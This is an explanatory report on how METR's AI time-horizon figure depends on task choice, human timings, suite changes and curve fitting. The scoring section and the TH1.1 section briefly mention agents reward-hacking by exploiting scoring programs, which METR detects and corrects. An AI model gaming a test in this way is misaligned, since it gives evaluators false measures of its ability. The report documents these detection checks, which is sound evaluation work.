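# How far the AI task time-horizon figure depends on tasks, success threshold, human times and curve fitting

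## What does the time-horizon figure say, and how is it calculated?

The task-completion time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person needs for the same task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in March 2025 and has since published figures for many leading models. Its chart of these figures against model release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of how fast AI is advancing.

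METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its staff split off from another AI safety non-profit in 2023 to give the public and policymakers credible outside evaluations of leading models. It has about 30 people and an office in Berkeley, California. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits but no cash, and in exchange METR helps test their models.

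The measure grew out of problems with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, write that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems, and that developers often pick problems because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people. Models also reach the top score on each new test faster and faster. No single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, to score on and hard enough to challenge a 2025 model. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, researchers are left with many short trend lines that they can't join, because a score on one test has no fixed relation to a score on another.

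Human working time puts a quiz question and a day-long engineering project on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with an earlier proposal to rank AI systems by length of task, but they collected the data for it. They also had a practical use in mind, because many developers of leading models have committed to choosing their safety measures according to measured capabilities, and such commitments depend on reliable measurements.

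### What the number means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task duration, "measured by human expert completion time", at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent is a model together with the software that gives it tools and lets it act step by step. Fithian (2026) independently recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and describes the quantity the same way, as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability.

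In a note that METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an agent can work on its own, as people often assume. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. METR does not publish how long the agents take, since that varies with the computing provider and the set-up.

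The word "serial" means that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could each take one, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A manager also cannot tell from the figure how much work to hand over. The agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and METR points out that some work, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation either. Even if the AI needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more labour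 to fix.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the human times used for comparison come from people with little or no background, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions, can be scored by a computer, and involve no colleagues or clients. For these reasons, METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

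### Collecting the tasks and timing people on them

The calculation starts with a set of tasks. For the March 2025 measurement, TH1, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources and had people complete each one at least once to make sure the instructions were sufficient.

The researchers wrote 66 of the tasks themselves and named the set Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA. Each is a single multiple-choice or fill-in step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. They needed these short tasks because the others start at about a minute, which is too long to tell early models apart. In one three-second example, the test-taker picks the shell script (a list of commands for the operating system) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. The team wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempt them.

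Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection that covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. They range in length from one minute to around 30 hours. Each has written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a scoring program, and an agent can solve all of them by typing text commands. In one of the shortest, a person looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the person gets JSON data files and examples of the same data in a different layout, and has to infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them.

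The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench. They are open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering that should each take an expert about eight hours. As an example of a task this long, Kwa and colleagues describe speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data. The programmer has to rewrite the slow parts to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirty-fold speedup, and keep every existing function working.

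Almost two fifths of the tasks in TH1 took under a minute, while only 14 took eight hours or more. That balance was sensible for a chart that reached back to 2019, but it became a weakness as models improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more.

Each task then needs a human time, so METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt most of the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and know that they should finish as quickly as possible. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, found by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one baseliner takes one hour and another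 takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks, so the scale mixes measurement with judgement.

### Running the agent and scoring it

To test a new model, METR first tries different scaffolds, the software that supplies the tools and manages the model's steps, on a small set of practice tasks. It picks one, fixes obvious faults, and then launches six independent runs on every task in the real suite, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. In theory, these runs, somewhat over a thousand in total, take about a day, but with breakdowns and checking the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

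The scoring program gives each run a score from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR sets a threshold by hand, and a run at or above it counts as a pass. Staff also look for reward hacking, meaning runs that earned their score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Each task then has two numbers, the time it takes a person and how many of the agent's six runs passed.

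### Fitting the success curve

Plotted against task length, the pass rates form a ragged cloud that drifts downwards to the right. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve through the cloud, the logistic curve, with the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the probability that the agent completes it, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent, choosing the pair that best fits its passes and failures.

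With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). For an invented agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, a 30-minute task gives t/h = 0.5, so p = 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. A four-hour task gives t/h = 4, so p = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A one-hour task gives t/h = 1, so p is 50% whatever the value of β. The fitted value h is therefore the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR takes its 80% horizon from the same curve, at the point where p is 80%.

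The slope affects predicted success at every task length away from that crossing. Suppose another agent also has a one-hour horizon but a β of 2. Its predicted success is 80% on the 30-minute task and 6% on the four-hour task. A third agent with the same horizon and a β of 0.5 would manage 59% and 33%. All three agents would sit at the same height on METR's chart, even though the one with a β of 2 would be the best choice for half-hour jobs.

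Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as having completed some tasks that would take skilled humans roughly 16 hours. This is a much weaker claim than saying it has a 16-hour horizon, because on the toy curve with β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

A model with a predicted success rate of 50% can still pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon at the time was around 2 hours 17 minutes, in the middle of that range. So its chance of completing a particular two-hour task may well be close to 0% or 100%, and the horizon does not help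 to tell which.

Kwa and colleagues at METR give less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks when they fit the curve. HCAST and SWAA both contain such families, which include tasks like building a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one. An agent that can do one task can usually do similar ones, so a dozen crosswords carry much less information than a dozen unrelated tasks. Without this weighting, an agent that was good at crosswords would get an inflated horizon because the suite contains many of them.

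The approach borrows from item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. Exam designers use it to estimate each question's difficulty from candidates' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, based on the time it takes a person, and use it to predict whether the AI will pass. This depends on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve and found that the assumption fails for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes but holds fairly well elsewhere.

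### The confidence interval

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with its figures, calculated with a hierarchical bootstrap. Its code draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family the same way, then draws from the agent's recorded attempts at each task. It fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the bootstrap.

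The uncertainty around a time-horizon estimate can be wide. On TH1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is more than four times the estimate. METR's note says its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Comparisons between two models are a little more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

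The procedure redraws task families, tasks and attempts, but keeps the human times and the shape of the curve fixed. If METR has misjudged how long its eight-hour tasks take people, every redraw contains the same error and the interval does not widen to reflect it. Redrawing software tasks also cannot show how well the agent would do on other kinds of task. The interval is best read as the uncertainty that remains if one accepts METR's tasks, human times and curve.

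### The headline figures so far

The table gives the 50% horizon for models that set a new high or changed how people read the chart. METR does not measure every release, and at times it has had no figure for prominent models such as GPT-5.5.

| Model | METR's date | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval, or what stands in for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | TH1 | about 50 min | roughly half to double the figure |
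| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | roughly half to double the figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | TH1.1 | roughly 16 h | METR calls values above 16 h unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | TH2 | about one work week | second-hand figure |

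The ranges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are based on a rule of thumb in METR's note that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

The rows are not one consistent series, because the task suite changed from TH1 to TH1.1. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on TH1, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as three hours in a list made after the move to TH1.1. The method also changed slightly. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the part of the curve fit that limits extreme parameter values, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

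The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is thirteen times the bottom. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it cannot to pin down a horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With few failures among the long tasks, it is hard to tell where the curve falls, because a horizon of 12 hours and one of 40 would produce much the same record of passes. This is called saturation, and it explains why the notice about values above 16 hours appeared on METR's page on the day it added Mythos Preview.

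METR responded by building longer tasks. The last row of the table, TH2, comes from its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. That wording suggests that at least some of the times at the top of the scale are now estimates for tasks that no baseliner has worked through from start to finish.

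The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, deserves more caution than the others because it is secondhand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so a week is a little under 40 hours. If the figure is a 50% horizon like the rest, it is more than double the roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview six months earlier. It is also about three times the estimate for Opus 4.6, though still within that model's published interval.

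## How much does the figure move when the software tasks change?

The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and the 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview come from different task suites, so the tasks may account for some of the gap between them. METR's previous change of suite, from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, gives an idea of how much. METR re-measured 14 models that already had TH1 figures and published the old and new results side by side. Because the models had not changed, any difference in their horizons must come from the tasks, the testing software or chance.

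### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. All the new tasks come from HCAST and were left out of the original measurement, but later passed METR's quality checks. METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, agents could easily cheat the scoring, or the scoring program had errors. Of the 53 updates, 27 changed the task's definition, 13 changed its human time and 13 changed both. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

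The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human baselines for only five of the 31 and used estimated times for the rest.

The table gives horizons in minutes for seven of the re-measured models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The TH1.1 figures date from January 2026, before METR's March correction to the curve fit.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
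|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

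The horizons of the two oldest models in the table fell, and those of the five newer ones rose. GPT-5's rose by an hour and a quarter, although the model itself did not change. These opposite shifts widened the gap between the oldest and newer models. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1, and about 61 times on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, however, went from twice GPT-5's to one and a half times. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a clearly longer horizon than the March version on TH1, but the two are level on TH1.1.

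METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural consequence of updating a task pool without rigid selection criteria, and considers the improved suite worth a slight change in the quantity being estimated. The pattern in the table would appear if the added tasks of a few minutes were harder for AI than the old tasks of the same length, and the added tasks of a few hours were easier. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, but the curve fit uses only human time to measure difficulty.

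METR also says that updating the suite showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. It had described its selection principles in several places, and the original paper described the suite as datasets meant to capture skills required for research or software engineering, a description that many different collections of tasks would fit. There is no agreed list of software tasks that METR could sample from, as a pollster samples from a country's voters, so there is no fact about which of the two figures for GPT-5 is closer to the truth.

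The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The exception in the table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR's intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1 in some form. Two estimates that share most of their tasks should be much closer together than two independent ones. METR makes this point about its two trend lines, and it also applies to single models.

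Adding long tasks narrowed the interval most for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model and the one that had been closest to the end of the scale. Its upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. GPT-5's interval stayed about as wide in relative terms, with the upper limit about four times the lower one on both suites.

### How much the testing software contributed

METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. It moved from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The software matters because it comes with its own scaffold, including the prompts the agent receives.

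To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran several models on both platforms. For three of them, it published a 50% horizon for each combination of old or new tasks with old or new software. The table gives these horizons in minutes.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
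| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The effect of changing the tasks depends on the platform. For o3, the new tasks lengthen the horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. The increases differ because moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks, while on the new tasks the platform changes horizons by at most three minutes. The move also shortened GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks by about a third. Neither the new tasks nor the move to Inspect changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon much.

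METR also ran two stronger models on the old tasks with both platforms. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes on Vivaria to 270 on Inspect, so the 11% rise in its published figure combines a fall of about 7% with the change of platform and a rise of about 19% with the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose 34% with the same change of platform, from 122 minutes to 164.

Chance affects these comparisons as well as the platform, because an agent does not behave the same way every time it attempts a task. METR used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between a model's two scores on each task is larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold slightly improved their performance. METR did not report a significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its horizon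 moved by a third. So a shift of that size can apparently come from little more than rerunning the same tasks.

When METR compared scores by task instead of by model, scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. METR examined the outlying tasks in detail and found no systematic pattern. It concludes that most of the change between TH1 and TH1.1 came from the tasks and random noise during runs, and that the evaluation software accounts for a relatively small share.

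The March 2023 GPT-4 result supports this. METR ran that model's 32k version on the new tasks while it was still using Vivaria, before OpenAI retired the model, so the new platform did not contribute to the fall in its time horizon. GPT-5 had the largest rise in the table, 55%, but METR did not include it in either platform comparison, so it is unknown how much of that rise came from the tasks alone.

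### Removing the public tasks

A model can also do well on a task because the task was in its training data. METR keeps the instructions and solutions for most of its suite private to prevent this. The exceptions in TH1.1 are 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%): one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five of the RE-Bench tasks that METR kept. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks.

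In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, the longest at the time, fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR then looked for the tasks responsible. The table lists every public task that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once, and compares the two models' success rates.

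| Public task | Source | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| NanoGPT chat RL | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust CodeContests inference | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

The average success rate across the four RE-Bench tasks rose from 25% to about 97%. METR attributes almost all of the gap between the two models on the public tasks to these problems.

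When METR asked about the result, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks in the suite. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. METR's preferred explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks all involve optimisation, where the agent has to improve a measurable result step by step, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this. Opus 4.6 also did very well on similar AI research tasks that Anthropic ran for the model's documentation.

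If METR is right, the scores are legitimate and the 12-hour figure is accurate for this suite, but it still depends on how many optimisation problems of around eight hours the suite contains. A suite whose long tasks were mostly debugging could have given the same model a much lower figure. METR sees the episode as an example of how much a small number of tasks can affect a horizon.

The horizon depends far more on where tasks fall on the time scale than on how many there are. METR reports that leaving out all 66 SWAA tasks, more than a quarter of the suite, changes the horizons by less than 10%. These tasks take people under a minute, and a recent model passes nearly all of them whether its horizon is 7 hours or 12. The RE-Bench problems lie close to the point where the curve for Opus 4.6 crosses 50%, so passing them lengthens its horizon.

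Task-family weights cannot be the main reason for this effect, because METR found that dropping them changes horizons by less than 10%. They could still add to it. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of 20 has a weight of about 0.22 and a task in a family of its own has a weight of 1. The names of the RE-Bench tasks suggest that each forms its own family and so has full weight.

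Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 would be about a fifth ahead of GPT-5.2's roughly six hours, assuming that GPT-5.2's figure changed as little as most others did. A lead of a fifth is close to what the earlier trend would predict for two months, while a doubling looks like a sudden acceleration. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

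### Saturation and the 16-hour warning

In January 2026 METR wrote that even TH1.1 had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, which leads to saturation. The suite's roughly 230 tasks, from about 80 families, were spread over lengths from one second to no more than 30 hours.

On such a suite, just a few passed tasks can separate two long horizons. Suppose an agent's success curve has a slope of 0.6, roughly what METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 imply. The curve predicts 47% success on a task that takes a person 15 hours if the agent's horizon is 12 hours, and 64% if its horizon is 40 hours. Over the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, that difference amounts to five or six more passes.

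Agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so the result also depends on which 31 tasks METR happened to include. When the success rate is near one half, chance in the selection of tasks typically changes the number passed by two or three, enough to make a 12-hour horizon look like 8 or 20 hours. On TH1, which has 14 long tasks, agents with 12-hour and 40-hour horizons would differ by only two or three tasks, hardly more than the difference chance would produce.

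Neither suite provides evidence beyond 30 hours. In its March note, METR says that the data do not meaningfully constrain the right-hand end of the curve, so the curve's shape there depends on the agent's results on shorter tasks. An estimate for a model near the end of the scale therefore depends more on the assumptions of the curve fit. METR gives this as the reason its checks change the figure for Opus 4.6 more than the figures for weaker models.

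The 16-hour limit that METR set in May 2026 is cautious, since some of the tasks are longer than that. But an estimate at 16 hours needs a fair number of tasks longer than 16 hours, and TH1.1 had few. A few months earlier, David Rein of METR had said of Opus 4.6, in a remark that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Critics had pointed out the shortage of tasks before METR put a limit on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published around the time of that model's TH1 result, criticizes the test for covering only 14 samples and links to Shashwat Goel's critique, *How to game the METR plot*. TH1 had 170 tasks, so the 14 must be the number in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time. The criticism is wrong about the size of the whole test but still has force against the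 headline figure, because the tasks near a model's horizon do most to determine that figure.

The measure is also easier to game because a few tasks have so much influence on it. Even without seeing METR's private tasks, a developer that knew the suite's longer tasks were mostly in machine learning and cybersecurity could train its model heavily on similar work, and the horizon would rise faster than the model's general ability. The public RE-Bench tasks show how large the effect could be, since strong performance on one type of problem raised Opus 4.6's horizon by nearly five hours. Opus 4.6's developer does not seem to have gamed the measure, but a developer that tried to could produce the same pattern, and readers could not tell the two cases apart using METR's figures alone.

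METR has accepted most of the statistical criticism. According to The Decoder, it described the upper limit of more than 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 as probably noise from limited data. About a month later, it more than doubled the number of long tasks. In the March note, METR says the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, but argues that the confidence intervals already include it. This holds as long as the tasks in the suite resemble the ones METR might have chosen, but redrawing tasks from the suite cannot produce a 60-hour task when the longest one takes 30 hours.

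Another objection is that saturation is an artefact of the 50% threshold. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* was a response to claims that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. He accepts that the model basically solves METR's prepared tasks at the 50% level, but argues that the suite has plenty of headroom at 80% success, and even more at 95%. He is right about the headroom, because a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon and so falls in a range where the suite has both shorter and longer tasks. Users who care about reliability could get a usable figure from TH1.1 even for a model whose 50% horizon is too long for the suite to measure. But this does not fix the 50% figure, which METR's chart and most news reports use.

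### The longer tasks of TH2

To address this, METR added longer tasks in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, METR also added tasks that are more open-ended. The update includes some tasks that require judgement, on which models did much worse.

Faisal reports a time horizon of about one work week (40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra, which is longer than any task in TH1.1. On the old suite, a 40-hour horizon would have come entirely from extending the curve past the last data point. The longer tasks were therefore necessary for the figure to be meaningful, though it remains uncertain.

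The change of suite makes it hard to compare Astra with earlier models. If TH2 raised Astra's figure by the same proportion as TH1.1 raised GPT-5's, Astra might have scored about 26 hours on tasks like the old ones. That would be 60% above Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, instead of 150%. This calculation is only an illustration, and TH2 could equally have lowered Astra's figure, as TH1.1 did for both versions of GPT-4.

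There is some reason to expect a bigger shift this time. All the tasks that METR added for TH1.1 came from HCAST, already the largest source in the suite, and horizons still moved by up to 57%. The tasks that METR added in November differ from the old ones in kind as well as length. An open-ended task may be harder for an agent than a tightly specified one that takes a person the same time, or easier if the scoring is more lenient, and it's impossible to tell which from the human time.

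Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show whether human time still tracks difficulty for AI. He considers this especially important when longer tasks are added to an existing benchmark, as METR did a month after his paper appeared. Human time tracked AI difficulty fairly well on the longer tasks he examined, but the longest of those was 30 hours.

The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so they do not present the longer tasks as a complete solution. The required task length grows quickly with the horizon. Based on the success curve, to see an agent with a 40-hour horizon fail four times out of five, METR would need tasks of about 160 hours if the slope is 1, and about 400 hours if it is 0.6. For one person, that is nearly a full working month in the first case and about two and a half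 months in the second.

To measure human times for those tasks, METR would need people to do them too. At 160 hours per task, the 2,529 hours that baseliners worked for all of TH1 would cover about 16 tasks, assuming one attempt at each and that every attempt succeeded.

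## What happens to the figure when the work is not software?

When Kwa and colleagues announced the measure in March 2025, they wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. This suggests that the best model, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes on mostly software tasks, could have a much shorter one in other work.

### Horizons estimated from other benchmarks

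METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first systematic comparison. METR ran almost no new tests and fitted the same S-shaped curve to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long each task takes a person. For multiple-choice tests, it added a term for the score a guesser would get.

Most public leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. For these leaderboards, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. This slope is per doubling of task length, so it corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in the formula given earlier.

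Suppose an invented benchmark has three tasks, which take a person 10, 30 and 90 minutes, and a model scores 75% overall. With a β of 0.87, the fitted horizon is about 126 minutes, longer than any of the tasks. With a β of 2, it is about 75 minutes. METR warns that the method can be very inaccurate when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, and that many of its estimates extend beyond the tasks. On METR's own suite, though, the shortcut came within a factor of two of the full calculation, and usually within 25%.

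| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | separate method | about 20 months |
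| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | METR gave none | none |

METR's software suite was in the middle of the first group, so software was not an outlier among intellectual tasks. Computer use was about two years behind. In OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. METR suggests that poor tools may explain the short horizons, but doubts that this applies to WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of relying on an image.

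The human times behind these estimates are rougher than those in METR's own suite. For OSWorld, METR used the length of the demonstrations and corrected for the 72% success rate of the people who tried the tasks. For the maths contest, it divided the exam's three hours among its 15 questions. OSWorld is also the only benchmark of its kind for which METR had usable data. Errors like these are too small to account for a gap of 40 to 100 times, but the estimates are too rough to distinguish 40 from 100.

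### Work where human time predicts little

METR gave a horizon only for benchmarks where longer tasks were clearly harder for models. It left a benchmark out if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28. Video-MME, which tests models with questions about videos, failed this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this trend, METR found that the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. That would not show that the model can replace 17 hours of skilled work.

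One possible explanation was that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this on CG-Bench, which records the length of the segments a viewer needs to see. It ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions and still found no clear relationship between the length of those segments and success. Each doubling lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, and the error range included zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, whereas a longer programming job usually has more steps. People can also skip around in a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they need to answer the question.

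The same problem appears inside software. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with a price. A higher price should mean more hours of work, but OpenAI's o1 did not perform significantly differently on expensive and cheap jobs. METR called this surprising, because the skills seem close to those in its own suite, and still did not explain it in its January 2026 note. Price is only a stand-in for time, and clients may pay more for urgency or because they have larger budgets. The result therefore does not refute the link METR found between human time and difficulty in its own tasks, but it does mean that the link needs checking for each new collection of tasks, even for programming.

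For such cases METR recommends a plain percentage score or a measure of how much faster people work with the AI's help. The link between human time and AI success can also weaken over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, human time predicted the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo quite well but that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly.

The January 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee, a physical task, at about two minutes. On TH1's software tasks, the same model's horizon was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long.

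### What a mixed workload does to the horizon

Few jobs consist of only one kind of work. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours on software and 12 minutes on everything else, a gap of 60 times, with β = 1 for both. If a share w of the tasks at every length is software, the overall success rate on tasks of length t, in minutes, is

w/(1 + t/720) + (1 − w)/(1 + t/12)

The table gives the length at which this blended rate crosses 50%. These are arithmetic on invented inputs, not measurements.

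| Share of software tasks | Length at which blended success is 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours |
| 90% | about 9.7 hours |
| 75% | about 6.3 hours |
| 50% | about 1.5 hours |
| 25% | about 23 minutes |
| 0% | 12 minutes |

When 75% of the tasks are software, the agent must complete about two thirds of them to succeed half the time overall, because it fails nearly all the other tasks that take several hours. It reaches that rate on software tasks roughly half as long as its software horizon. When 50% of the tasks are software, even an agent that completed every software task would barely reach 50% overall on long tasks. The overall horizon drops to 93 minutes, where the agent completes 89% of the software tasks and 11% of the rest.

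When about half the tasks are software, the blended success rate falls slowly with task length, from 62% for half-hour tasks to 40% for four-hour tasks. A small change in the mix therefore shifts the horizon a lot. The horizon is about 64 minutes with 45% software and about two and a quarter hours with 55%.

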